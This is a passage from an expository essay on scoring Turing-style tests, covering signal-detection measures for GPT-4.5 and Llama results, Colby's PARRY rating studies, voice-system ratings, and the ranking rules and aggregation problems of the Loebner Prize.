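where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. Judges picked the human over ELIZA in 102 games out of 133, so $P$ is 0.767. The matching $z$ is 0.73, and multiplying by 1.414 gives a $d'$ of 1.03. For Llama with its persona, judges were right only 43.7 per cent of the time, and $d'$ comes out at −0.22. For GPT-4.5 with its persona it is −0.86. A negative value means that the machine, on average, struck the judges as more human than the people did.

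When there is one hidden party, $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the share of humans that judges call human and $F$ is the share of machines they call human. For the 2024 test this gives 0.34 for GPT-4, 0.44 for GPT-3.5 and 1.21 for ELIZA. ELIZA was therefore about as easy to spot in 2024 as in the later experiment. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, but on this model it would have lost to the human in about 59 games out of 100 if they had seen the two side by side.

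That last figure assumes that the bell curves have the shape and width given by the theory, which nobody can determine from a single percentage. It also assumes that seeing two parties at once changes only the choice. Jones and Bergen expected the direct comparison to make it harder for the machine to be taken for a human, in which case 59 would be too low.

### The best deceiver and the closest imitation

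If the aim is a machine that judges can't tell from a human, the best $d'$ is zero, and a machine can score above or below that. Ranking the six candidates by how close their $d'$ is to zero gives a different order from ranking them by fooling rate.

| Candidate | $d'$ | Place by fooling rate | Place by closeness to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | −0.86 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | −0.22 | 2 | 1 |
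| Llama 3.1 without persona | 0.42 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 0.53 | 4 | 3 |
| ELIZA | 1.03 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 1.11 | 6 | 6 |

GPT-4.5 with the persona drops from first place to fourth, behind GPT-4.5 without it. The persona greatly raised the model's win rate but made it somewhat less indistinguishable from a human.

A machine can reasonably be marked down for being too convincing, because its conversations may still reveal which party is the machine. A judge who had read the study and chose whichever party seemed less human would correctly identify the human in 73 of 100 games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Ordinary judges were right about ELIZA in 77 of 100. The conversations therefore contain nearly as much information about who is who in GPT-4.5's case as in ELIZA's, but most judges drew the wrong conclusion from it.

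Jones and Bergen grant that being significantly different from people, even in the "better" direction, might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. But they reply that people differ too. If two real humans competed, one might well win most of the time because of personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. A machine might be like that person. They add that the human players might have done just as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

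The reply rebuts the claim that a rate of 73 per cent is inhuman. It doesn't restore GPT-4.5 to first place for closeness to humans, because a person who wins 73 per cent of the time is also easy to tell from other people. Every game in the experiment paired a human with a machine, so the results don't show how many people would win that often. A few hundred games between pairs of humans would answer that question.

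The best way to rank systems depends on what the tester wants to know. Ranking by fooling rate suits someone worried about fraud, since a bot that is more convincing than a real person is no less useful to a swindler. Ranking by closeness to 50 per cent suits someone who wants a program to stand in for human volunteers in an experiment. The study's statistical rule fits the first purpose better, because a machine passes if its rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, however far above it is.

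The order by closeness also turns out to be much less stable. Here are the fooling rates for each group of judges separately.

| Candidate | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

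The two groups rank the systems in almost the same order by fooling rate. Only the two models without a persona change places, and their rates are nearly equal. The rankings by closeness to 50 per cent differ more. GPT-4.5 with its persona comes second among the undergraduates but last of the six among the Prolific participants, just behind GPT-4o. Llama with its persona comes first among the undergraduates but third among the Prolific participants, whose rate was closest to 50 per cent for Llama without a persona. Llama with its persona ranks first in the pooled figures partly because they average a group it fooled less than half the time with one it fooled nearly two thirds of the time.

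More gullible judges should raise every machine's fooling rate but leave the ranking by fooling rate the same. The rate that counts as indistinguishable from a human stays fixed, so machines that were just below it end up above it, and the ranking by closeness to it changes.

### Six tasks and six winners

The judges in all these conversations were testing one skill, whereas Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tested six in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. The three language tasks were writing a caption for a picture, giving the first word that a cue word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour in an image, listing three objects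 in it, and moving one's gaze around it.

An earlier version of the work, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the procedure in detail. In the main tests a judge saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a human or a machine. For eye movements, the judge watched an animation of dots moving over the picture. Half the answers came from humans, though the judges didn't know the proportion. Zhang and colleagues summarise each task with a number that they call imitation detectability,

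$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\,p(H|H) + p(M|M)\,\big]$$

where $p(H|H)$ is the share of human answers that judges call human and $p(M|M)$ is the share of machine answers that they call machine. This is the same average that gave 56.5 per cent for GPT-4 above. A value of 0.5 means that judges can't tell the two apart and 1 means that they always can.

| Task | Human answers that judges called human | Machine answers that judges called human | Detectability | Best imitator, with its fooling rate |
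|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 54% | 0.57 | BLIP, 63% |
| Word association | 58% | 53% | 0.53 | GPT-3, 59% |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 0.57 | Blenderbot, 67% when talking to another AI |
| Main colour | 55% | 39% | 0.58 | Google's image service, 42% |
| Objects | 53% | 37% | 0.58 | Detectron, 49% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | IVSN, 57% |

Detectability was nearly the same for all six tasks, but the machines' fooling rates were much higher for language than for vision. The fooling rates differed because judges were more likely to say "machine" about colours and objects, whether a human or a machine had answered. Without the rate for the humans, a reader would have mistaken this tendency for a weakness in the machines.

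Each task had a different winner, but most of the agents were specialists that attempted only one task, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the ranking of agents changes with the task. BLIP, for example, writes captions but does not predict eye movements. Google's service attempted two of the vision tasks, coming first for colour and second for objects, with 35 per cent against Detectron's 49.

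In the conversation task, the chatbot Blenderbot passed for human 67 per cent of the time when it talked to another AI, more often than humans did when they talked to each other (64 per cent). When it talked to a human, its rate was 49 per cent. Judges may find a machine easier to spot when they can compare its lines with a person's.

Only one agent, ChatGPT-4o, is described as attempting all six tasks, and its detectability ranged from 0.44 for objects to 0.56 for eye movements. The formula is described as running from 0.5 to 1, but it can fall below 0.5, just as $d'$ can fall below zero, when judges find the machine's output more human than people's, as they did with ChatGPT-4o's lists of objects. Both scores are 0.06 from 0.5, so the model imitates people equally well at both tasks if the measure is closeness to 0.5, whereas objects are its best task and eye movements its worst if the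 measure is detectability alone.

How often a program fools judges is also a poor guide to how well it does on ordinary measures of quality. Zhang and colleagues compared captioning programs on standard scores, which measure how closely a program's caption matches human-written captions for the same picture. A program called GIT scored higher than BLIP, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones.

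All of these judges read finished answers and could not ask questions. When Zhang and colleagues let judges question a human and GPT-3.5 side by side through a phone app, the judges identified the machine in all seven conversations in which it pretended to be human. With so few conversations, that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 65 per cent. GPT-3.5 also tended to announce that it was an AI when a question touched on politics or violence. A second run, with 28 participants and 188 trials, used a Llama model with its safeguards switched off. These judges made some mistakes, but fewer as the conversations got longer.

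## Rating scales: judges say how much of a property they see

In 1971 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University asked judges to rate PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, rather than say whether it was human. As far as they knew, nobody had tested a model of human mental processes this way before.

Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, described PARRY, a program that answered questions in typed psychiatric interviews, and said that its success would depend on whether judges could tell it from real paranoia. PARRY searched each message for patterns that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a stored number called anger, a threat raised one called fear, and either raised mistrust. Friendly and neutral messages lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made sentence from a list matched to the topic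 and the current levels.

### What Colby changed in Turing's design

Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, thought the man-woman game was a weak experiment because nobody is an expert at recognising women over a teletype, the answer has only two values, and the result depends on the man's skill at deception, which an ordinary man may lack. They had also learned not to tell judges that a computer might be involved, because judges then ask questions meant to catch the computer and neglect the property under test.

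They started from a 1968 proposal by the social psychologist Robert Abelson. Judges try to tell two kinds of people apart, for example men from women, and a program secretly takes the place of one of the men. Suppose judges pick out the woman 70 per cent of the time when the other party is a real man. If they do so 90 per cent of the time against the program, it is "too male", and if they do so only 55 per cent of the time, it isn't male enough. A tester learns whether the program is off and in which direction.

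Colby's group kept Abelson's idea of a named dimension but asked judges for a rating instead of a choice. They picked paranoia partly because it was one of the few diagnoses that psychiatrists of the time agreed on, in 85 to 95 per cent of cases.

### Paranoia from 0 to 9

Eight psychiatrists each used a teletype to interview a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia and the program PARRY, one after the other. Half of them interviewed PARRY first. Nobody told them about the program until afterwards.

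After every reply, the psychiatrist rated both that reply and the patient so far from 0 (no paranoia) to 9 (extreme paranoia). In one interview, the psychiatrist gave PARRY's "People make me nervous" a 5. Three questions later, PARRY asked, "Do you know how the underworld operates?" The psychiatrist gave that reply a 9 and raised the patient's overall rating from 6 to 9.

Colby's group then mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists drawn at random from a professional directory, and 33 sent back ratings. Each rater read an interview with PARRY, an interview the same interviewer did with a paranoid patient, and an interview with a patient who wasn't paranoid. Nearly all the ratings of this last interview were zero, so communicating by teletype doesn't by itself make people look paranoid.

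The strong version of PARRY had delusions about the Mafia, and its anger, fear and mistrust rose quickly, while the weak version was only suspicious. The table combines both groups of psychiatrists and counts how often each party got the higher final rating.

| Version of PARRY | PARRY more paranoid | Tied | Patient more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

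Of the 35 psychiatrists who didn't give a tie, 15 (43 per cent) rated PARRY as the more paranoid. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 27 to 59 per cent, includes 50 per cent, so Colby and colleagues concluded that PARRY was a good simulation of a paranoid patient.

That conclusion depends on combining the two versions. Judges rated the strong version more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 13 untied pairs, and the weak version in only 4 of 22. Judges tossing coins would produce splits that uneven about 2 per cent of the time for the strong version and less than 1 per cent for the weak one, though these judges weren't fully independent, because they read the same eight sets of interviews. So psychiatrists could tell each version from the patients by its level of paranoia, and the 43 per cent is an average of one program that was too paranoid and one that was not paranoid enough. The order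 of the ratings is the better result, because Colby's group had built the strong version to be more paranoid, and psychiatrists who didn't know this rated it above the patients and the weak version below them.

The group also used the ratings of individual replies. For each judge they pooled the replies of PARRY and the patient, ranked them from least to most paranoid, and added up the ranks of PARRY's replies. If PARRY gave $n$ replies, the patient gave $m$, and PARRY's ranks add up to $R$, then

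$$Z = \frac{R - \frac{n(n+m+1)}{2}}{\sqrt{\frac{nm(n+m+1)}{12}}}$$

This is the Mann-Whitney statistic. The term subtracted from $R$ is the sum of PARRY's ranks expected if the judge had assigned ratings at random, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that sum. For example, if a judge gives three PARRY replies 4, 7 and 9 and three patient replies 2, 5 and 6, PARRY's replies have ranks 2, 5 and 6, so $R$ is 13. The expected value is 10.5 and the standard deviation is 2.29, so $Z$ is about 1.1. A positive $Z$ means that the judge tended to rate PARRY's replies as more paranoid than the patients'.

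The $Z$ scores of the 41 judges averaged −0.02, very close to the zero expected if the two were indistinguishable. But their standard deviation was 1.68, when it would have been 1 if no judge could tell the two apart, and individual judges' scores ranged from −3.8 to +4.5. Much of this spread comes from the difference between the strong and weak versions, so the near-zero average has the same flaw as the 43 per cent.

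There were also very few patients. There were four according to the 1971 report, one of whom took part four times, and three according to Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974), one of whom took part six times. Mailing out more transcripts shows more precisely how psychiatrists see these particular men, but adds hardly any information about paranoid patients in general.

### The machine question

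Colby contrasted what he called the machine question (which party is the machine?) with the dimension question (how much of a named property does a party show?). He didn't expect the machine question to be much use, but his colleagues in artificial intelligence were curious about it.

Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, told them that one of the two patients was a computer model, and asked them which one it was. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. In case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, Colby and Hilf also asked 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both results are about what guessing would produce. The first result is presumably the source of the claim that PARRY fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists.

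It was an easy test, though, because the judges couldn't ask questions. The psychiatrists who had done the interviews didn't know that one of their patients might be a program, so they had no reason to ask questions meant to expose one. Colby and Hilf admitted that the 1971 model would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing.

*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes RANDOM-PARRY, a version of PARRY that chose its sentences at random, whatever the interviewer had said. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the transcripts went to 200 more. Of the 69 who answered the machine question, 34 were right. So RANDOM-PARRY did as well as PARRY, which tried to answer the questions. *Validation* concludes that a test a random model can pass is probably weak.

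I think this is right about Colby's test but too hasty about asking judges which party is the machine. Jones and Bergen's judges asked their own questions and usually caught ELIZA, which is about as simple as PARRY. Asking which party is the machine can expose a crude program if the judges do the questioning and have some idea of what to look for.

What remains of Colby's case is that the machine question doesn't tell a programmer what to fix.

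### Twelve dimensions

For the dimension question, Colby and Hilf wrote to another 400 psychiatrists and asked them to rate every reply in a pair of interviews, again from 0 to 9. Each psychiatrist rated four of the twelve dimensions, so each dimension had about forty judges. The table leaves out depression and mania, where the judges' ratings agreed no better than chance.

| Dimension | PARRY's average rating minus the patients' |
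|---|---|
| Mistrust | +2.1 |
| Linguistic noncomprehension (not understanding what was said) | +1.5 |
| Thought disorder | +1.5 |
| Suspiciousness | +1.5 |
| Bizarreness | +1.2 |
| Anger | +0.9 |
| Organic brain syndrome (signs of physical brain damage) | +0.3, not significant |
| Fear | −0.1, not significant |
| Ideas of reference (taking unrelated events to be about oneself) | −0.6, not significant |
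| Delusions | −1.6 |

As with $d'$, the best score here is zero. PARRY was too mistrustful and not deluded enough. Both findings are useful to its programmers, and so is the noncomprehension rating, which reflects a fault in the program's language processing that is unrelated to the theory of paranoia.

RANDOM-PARRY did much worse when about 25 psychiatrists rated it on four of the same dimensions. It scored 2.3 points above the patients for noncomprehension, 3.0 for thought disorder and 2.5 for bizarreness. Ordinary PARRY was significantly better than the random version on thought disorder and bizarreness. Its lead on noncomprehension was not significant, even though its main advantage was supposed to be that its replies depended on the question.

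Ratings also let the group measure progress. Colby's *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974) gives average ratings for linguistic comprehension (higher is better) of 5.25 for an earlier version, 5.48 for a new one called PARRY2, and 7.42 for patients. The improvement between versions is small but statistically significant. Asking judges to identify the machine could hardly have revealed it, since they were already guessing.

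### What paranoia excuses

The psychiatrists who rated RANDOM-PARRY as far more disordered than a patient had evidently noticed something wrong with it. Those who tried to say which party was the program still couldn't, probably because people expect strange answers from a psychiatric patient.

One interviewer's recorded comments show this happening. When he asked PARRY "How do you mean?", it replied "Shouldn't I be?", and he remarked that his question hadn't worked too well. He attributed a later dodge to evasiveness, which he said was common in paranoia. He called another answer a non-sequitur, but said the patient might have become too defensive to reply directly.

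Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, made this objection satirically in a letter published in 1974, in which he announced a program that simulated an autistic child by not responding to anything. The picture of autism is crude, but the argument is good. If the person being imitated does not respond, a program that does nothing will match them perfectly without teaching anyone about the condition. Eugene Goostman's claimed age and nationality similarly lowered the standard its replies had to meet in London.

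Colby doesn't mention the parody in his list of criticisms, but he answers a related one, that PARRY seemed paranoid only because its programmers had stocked it with paranoid sentences. He replies that RANDOM-PARRY had the same sentences and got much worse ratings, so the rules for choosing between them must matter. This is a fair answer to that criticism but not to Weizenbaum's, because a silent program and a silent patient would also get identical ratings on all twelve dimensions. Judges can only detect differences that the reference's behaviour gives them a chance to see.

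Colby conceded that people accept almost anything typed over a teletype as human, and that PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient but failed at being a person because it knew too little. He still counted the simulation as a success at the level of inputs and outputs in *Modeling a paranoid mind* (Colby, 1981), on the ground that clinicians couldn't tell it from a patient, even though his own ratings had found significant differences on seven of twelve dimensions.

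### Rating voices in 2026

Researchers still combine the two questions much as Colby did. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems available in 2025, which listen to a spoken remark and answer aloud. They recorded 28 people in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with the systems. They then collected 2,968 judgments from 397 players of an online game, who listened to a recording and said whether the second speaker was human. Players judged the systems human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, and real people human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

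To find out why the systems failed, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the second speaker on 18 dimensions, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like). The systems came close to people on remembering what had been said and following a logical thread. They did badly on rhythm, stress and intonation, on "um" and breathing sounds, and on emotion. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much. Developers can work on these specific faults, as Colby's group could work on PARRY's comprehension.

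Colby's psychiatrists rated anger or mistrust without being asked what was normal for a human, whereas in the newer study a 5 for accent means that the accent sounds human, not that it is strong. Every rating is therefore partly a judgment about whether the speaker is a machine. This makes the ratings easy to compare, but a student who decides early that the speaker is a machine may well mark it down on everything.

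The midpoint is also ambiguous. Students gave a 3 both when they couldn't decide and when the dimension never came up. Few 40-second conversations contain a metaphor or a switch between languages, so an average near 3 could mean that a system is halfway to sounding human or that nobody heard any evidence.

After the students had finished, three experts who knew which speakers were machines changed 29 per cent of the ratings, by an average of two points on a scale where the largest possible change is four. Li and colleagues defend the changes by pointing out that a computer judge trained on the revised ratings identified machines with 96 per cent accuracy, against 88 per cent for one trained on the originals. But one would expect that improvement if the experts' knowledge of the right answer had influenced their changes, so it isn't evidence that the revised ratings measured rhythm or emotion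 better.

### Questions taken from Turing tests

Colby took his dimensions from psychiatry, and those in the speech study came from experts working with a language model. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) extracted its dimensions from the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's three-party test, leaving out games with very short conversations. The language model GPT-5 read both conversations in each of the remaining 557 games, guessed which hidden party was human, and gave its reasons as general statements. It was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the people who had played those games.

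This produced 2,735 reasons, which they grouped and condensed into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style." GPT-5 next rated, from 1 to 5, how well each statement fitted each conversation. A statistical model found the weights that best separated humans from machines, and Hasan and colleagues kept the 16 statements with the largest weights. The score for a conversation is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i W_i + b$$

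where $A_i$ is the rating for statement $i$, $W_i$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant, −2.66. A score above zero means "probably human". It classifies 77 per cent of the conversations correctly.

Brief, casual replies have the largest weight, 1.37, and small typos add 0.71 per point. Natural, idiomatic phrasing has a weight of −0.73 and playful humour −0.31, although both were listed as signs of a human. A negative weight can arise when traits overlap, because each weight measures what a trait adds once the others are known. It may also matter that many of the machines in these games had instructions to play a slangy young person. The weights describe what separated people from machines in one experiment, so they aren't a general measure of what makes conversation human.

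In a new setting, the score works better for comparing conversations than for measuring how human each one is. Hasan and colleagues tried it on conversations between doctors and patients about cancer, 73 with a human in the patient's role and 73 with an AI. The humans averaged −1.66 and the AI −4.68. A randomly chosen human conversation would score higher than a randomly chosen AI one 91 per cent of the time. (That figure comes from the Mann-Whitney statistic, which Colby's group also used.) But converted directly to a probability, a score of −1.66 means only a 16 per cent chance that the conversation is human. Scores are lower for everyone in this setting because people talking to a doctor don't use emojis or lowercase slang.

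### One scale, many judges

Two of Colby's interviewers met the same patient, who told both of them that the Hell's Angels were after him. One rated him 4 overall on hearing this and reached 7 only at the end of the conversation. The other rated him 9 almost throughout and never went below 7. The conversations weren't identical, which may explain some of the difference in ratings, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

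A standard model of ratings explains how this can happen. Suppose that a judge forms an impression $z$ of how much of the property is present, and that cut-points $C_1$, $C_2$ and so on divide the line of possible impressions into the steps of the scale. The probability of a rating of $i$ or lower is

$$P(Y \le i) = \sigma(C_i - z)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Give one judge cut-points at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a five-point scale, and let the impression be 0. The most likely rating is 3, with a probability of 46 per cent. Now give a second judge the same impression but cut-points that are all two units higher. The most likely rating is 2, also with a probability of 46 per cent. They have seen the same thing and written down different numbers. The computer judge in the speech study uses this model, but with one evenly spaced set of cut-points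 per dimension for all the raters.

A shift like this distorts comparisons when different judges rate different candidates, but not when every judge rates every candidate. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby himself makes the mistake of comparing ratings from different groups of judges. He gives average ratings for thought disorder of 5.94 for RANDOM-PARRY, 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for patients, which puts PARRY 0.79 above the patients. But the 3.78 came from a different group of psychiatrists, who had rated the patients in their own transcripts at 2.29. Compared with those patients, PARRY was 1.49 too high, nearly twice the original gap. It was still closer to the patients than RANDOM-PARRY, which was 2.95 too high when compared with patients rated by the same judges.

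Judges can also differ in how much of the scale they use, which can distort averages even when every judge rates every candidate. Suppose two cautious judges each give candidate X a 5 and candidate Y a 4, while a third, who uses more extreme scores, gives X a 2 and Y a 6. Two of the three judges rate X higher, but Y has the higher average, 4.7 to 4.

A Turing-style test can partly correct for differences in how judges use a scale, because each judge can rate the reference as well as the candidate. Subtracting one rating from the other removes a judge's general harshness or generosity. Ranking each judge's own ratings, as Colby's group did for $Z$, also removes the effect of how widely a judge spreads the numbers. $Z$ then records how consistently one party outranks the other, but no longer by how much. This loss is probably acceptable, since psychiatrists seem to have been much surer of the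 order than of the numbers. The 94 per cent agreement that Colby cites for typed interviews was about which of two patients was more paranoid. One interviewer gave a reply a 4, then said that he would hate to have to justify it and that the reply alone would have got a 3.

Adjusting for harsh or cautious judges doesn't help when judges disagree about what they are rating. Colby's psychiatrists agreed no better than chance on depression and mania, so no such adjustment could turn their ratings into a measurement of either. PARRY did not differ significantly from the patients on either dimension, but ratings this unreliable would be unlikely to show a difference even if there was one.

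## Rankings: judges put the candidates in order

Colby's psychiatrists were more sure of the order than of the numbers, so it makes sense to ask judges only for an order. The annual Loebner Prize for chatbots did this when it began in 1991.

### Eight terminals in Boston

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, pledged 100,000 dollars for a program that could pass the Turing test. The psychologist Robert Epstein set up the contest with a committee that included Weizenbaum and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine. They spent nearly two years on the rules.

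Epstein explains in *The Quest for the Thinking Computer* why the committee dropped Turing's pairing of one machine with one human. A program might look good only because its human was dull, and the programs would never compete against one another. He also simulated contests scored with rating and confidence scales and found the results disappointing. The committee decided to have each judge rank all the terminals by how human the conversations seemed. The program with the best median rank (the middle one when its ranks are listed in order) would win. Epstein told the committee that the press would understand this method, that it would always produce a winner, and that it avoided the problems of rating scales.

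The committee also defined a pass by rank. A program passed if its median rank was at least as good as that of "a human confederate", so with several humans present it only had to match the least convincing one. Adding humans therefore made passing easier.

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the ballot. Judges wrote down the terminals' code letters from least to most human-like, then drew a line between the supposed computers and the supposed humans. Only the order counted towards the prize. (Shieber, who refereed the event, says the best average rank won, but Epstein, who designed the scoring, says median, and so does a later contestant.)

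The contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no expertise in computer science. They had to keep to the topic posted at each terminal, such as dry martinis. Faulty equipment eliminated two of the four humans, leaving six programs and two people.

Both humans ranked above all six programs. Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing, came first, and Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, came second. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", came third and won $1,500. Kenneth and Peter Colby's entry was just behind it.

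The lines judges drew on their ballots between humans and computers were more surprising. Five of the ten judges put Weintraub's program on the human side, two put the Colbys' program there, and one put a simulated seven-year-old there. In total, judges called a program human in eight of 60 verdicts. Three judges thought Clay, the human in Legg and Hutter's example who knew too much about Shakespeare, was a computer.

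Members of the audience watched the conversations on large screens and filled in forms. The 66 people who ranked all eight terminals agreed with the judges on the top three and their order. But only five of the 77 people who returned forms called Weintraub's program human. Epstein suspects that this was because the audience could talk among themselves. The fooling rate was a half among the judges and less than a tenth in the audience, yet the top three were in the same order, which is good evidence that ranks can be steadier than rates. The evidence would be stronger if the audience had watched different conversations.

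The audience's average ranks for the other five programs were equal. Each judge still had to order them, so a single judge's ranking can contain distinctions that the judge doesn't see.

### The two-human minimum

The organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals were human and at least two were computers. This would have done little harm with four humans taking part, but Shieber pointed out that with only two it forced some errors. A judge who took Clay for a computer had only one real human left, so had to call at least one program human to reach the minimum. A judge who took a program for a human didn't have to misjudge a real human, because the judge could count three humans.

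Shieber thought the instruction might explain one or two of the errors. Epstein replied in a letter that two judges had ignored it and drawn the line after a single terminal. Three of the five judges whom Weintraub's program fooled had also ranked it above one or both humans, so they had not called it human just to fill a quota. Epstein concluded that the instruction could have forced an error in at most two cases. Shieber answered that this was exactly his point.

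The true number may be one. If two judges each named only one human, both must have called a real person a computer without having to promote any program. They would account for two of the three mistakes about Clay, leaving one judge whom the rule could have forced. So the bias was real but small, and it did not directly affect the order. It did affect the verdicts that made the news, such as the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", which describes the lines rather than the ranks.

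### Bigger springs

Shieber's main objection was to the prize itself. He imagined an annual contest, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. Someone with springs on his shoes wins the first prize. Nobody can invent the airfoil in a year, so the other competitors build bigger springs, and after 25 years the organisers announce that human flight has made little progress. Meanwhile, Leonardo has been studying how birds fly, which helps in the long run but would never win the contest.

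Weintraub's program often returned the judge's own words with the pronouns switched, as ELIZA had done, and its nonsense could pass as whimsy. Shieber compared this to the way paranoia had excused PARRY, and thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win. The committee favoured clearer topics in 1992, but Weintraub won again with "men vs. women", against two other programs instead of five. Jason Hutchens, who won in 1996, described his entries as "nothing more than glorious hacks" in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997).

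In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner replied to Shieber that a prize certain to be awarded every year gives people time for long-term goals, because there will always be another contest. He also didn't mind if people worked on springs, since better springs would have helped Mozart, who complained about the rough mail coach ride to Vienna. Loebner wanted contestants to compete against each other rather than against somebody's idea of a perfect program.

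The first of these arguments is weak, because repeating a prize every year doesn't stop it from rewarding small tricks. The last is the best argument for ranking. Ranking can separate programs far below the human level, and it doesn't require a pass mark or agreement on what a 6 out of 10 means.

But Loebner also hoped the contest would "measure the state of the art", and a ranking can't do that. Education Week's *Answers* (1994) reports Weintraub's third win in a row, in a field of three programs and five people. Three wins don't show whether his program improved, stayed the same, or faced weaker rivals. The people changed too, so they couldn't serve as a fixed point for comparison. In the third contest, judges mistook two of the five people for programs, and one judge ranked Weintraub's program above both.

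### How the contest changed and ended

The original committee disbanded after four contests because its members objected to changes that Loebner wanted. The 1995 contest did not restrict topics, and Hutchens says that the programs did considerably worse than before. The programs themselves were not necessarily worse, since the judges could now ask trick questions and all worked in the computer industry, most as journalists.

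The panels also shrank. Salon (1997) published an account by the only human in a contest with five programs. Five judges ranked all six contestants. With only one human to compare against, a program could have passed by outranking that person, even if they typed awkwardly.

Loebner later used ranking only to break ties. Under his rules in *Loebner Prize 2006* (2005), four programs met four humans in pairs, and each of four judges split 100 points between each pair according to how human they seemed. Every program met every judge once and every human once. A program scored 1 each time it got at least 51 points, and the highest total won. A total of two would also have earned a silver medal and 25,000 dollars. If programs tied, the organisers turned each judge's points into ranks from 1 to 8 and added up each program's ranks. Judges couldn't use the same split twice, so no ranks could be equal.

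The tie-breaker could easily decide the contest, because four programs that fool nobody all tie on zero. The ranks it produces are a little odd, though, since a program that gets 45 points beside a wooden human outranks one that gets 30 beside a lively human, even if the second program talks better. Each program faced all four humans, which partly evens this out, but different judges did the scoring.

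Funding for the Loebner Prize stopped after Loebner died in 2016. According to BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* (2019), winning programs typically scored about 30 out of 100 in the final years. *Loebner Prize 2019* (2019), an unofficial announcement by the organiser, said the traditional format was unsustainable because the venue at Bletchley Park drew too few people to attract sponsors. The 2019 event was an exhibition in Swansea, where members of the public judged the chatbots and no humans competed. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reports 17 entries and a fifth win for Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku. BBC News' *Robot Bores* described the competition as defunct in November 2020.

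### Averaging the ranks

A contest with several judges needs a rule for combining their rankings, and the choice of rule can decide who wins. Suppose three judges rank the programs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Program | Rank from three judges | Rank from two judges | Average rank | Average rank without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | – |

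B has the best average rank, although three of the five judges prefer A to B. If C withdraws, A wins, even though no judge has changed their mind about A or B and C was never close to winning.

The average goes wrong because it treats places as equal steps, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. The two judges who prefer B to A rank C between them, so each puts B two places ahead, for a total of four. The other three judges each put A one place ahead, for a total of three. Without C, every judge separates A and B by one place, so A wins by three to two.

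One can defend the average here. If a judge finds room for another program between B and A, that is some evidence that the judge sees a wide gap. But the gap also depends on who happens to enter. On all five ballots C comes directly below B, as a slightly worse version of the same program might. So a developer could turn a loss into a win by entering an old version alongside the new one. (Hutchens entered two programs in 1996, but there is no sign that he had this in mind.)

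Epstein's median rule works better in this example. A's median rank is 1 and B's is 2, whether or not C takes part. With three programs and an odd number of judges, one withdrawal cannot reverse the median order of the other two. With four programs, two withdrawals can be enough to reverse the order of the remaining two.

| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | B | A |
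| 2 | B | A | C | D |
| 3 | A | C | D | B |
| 4 | A | D | C | B |
| 5 | B | A | D | C |

A has a median rank of 2 and the other three have 3, so A wins. If C and D are removed, judges 1, 2 and 5 all rank B first, so B wins.

No cleverer rule would remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three candidates, no rule for combining orders can do all of the following:

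- produce an order for the panel, whatever orders the judges hand in
- put X above Y whenever every judge does
- decide between X and Y only from how each judge orders those two, ignoring where the others come
- avoid simply copying one particular judge

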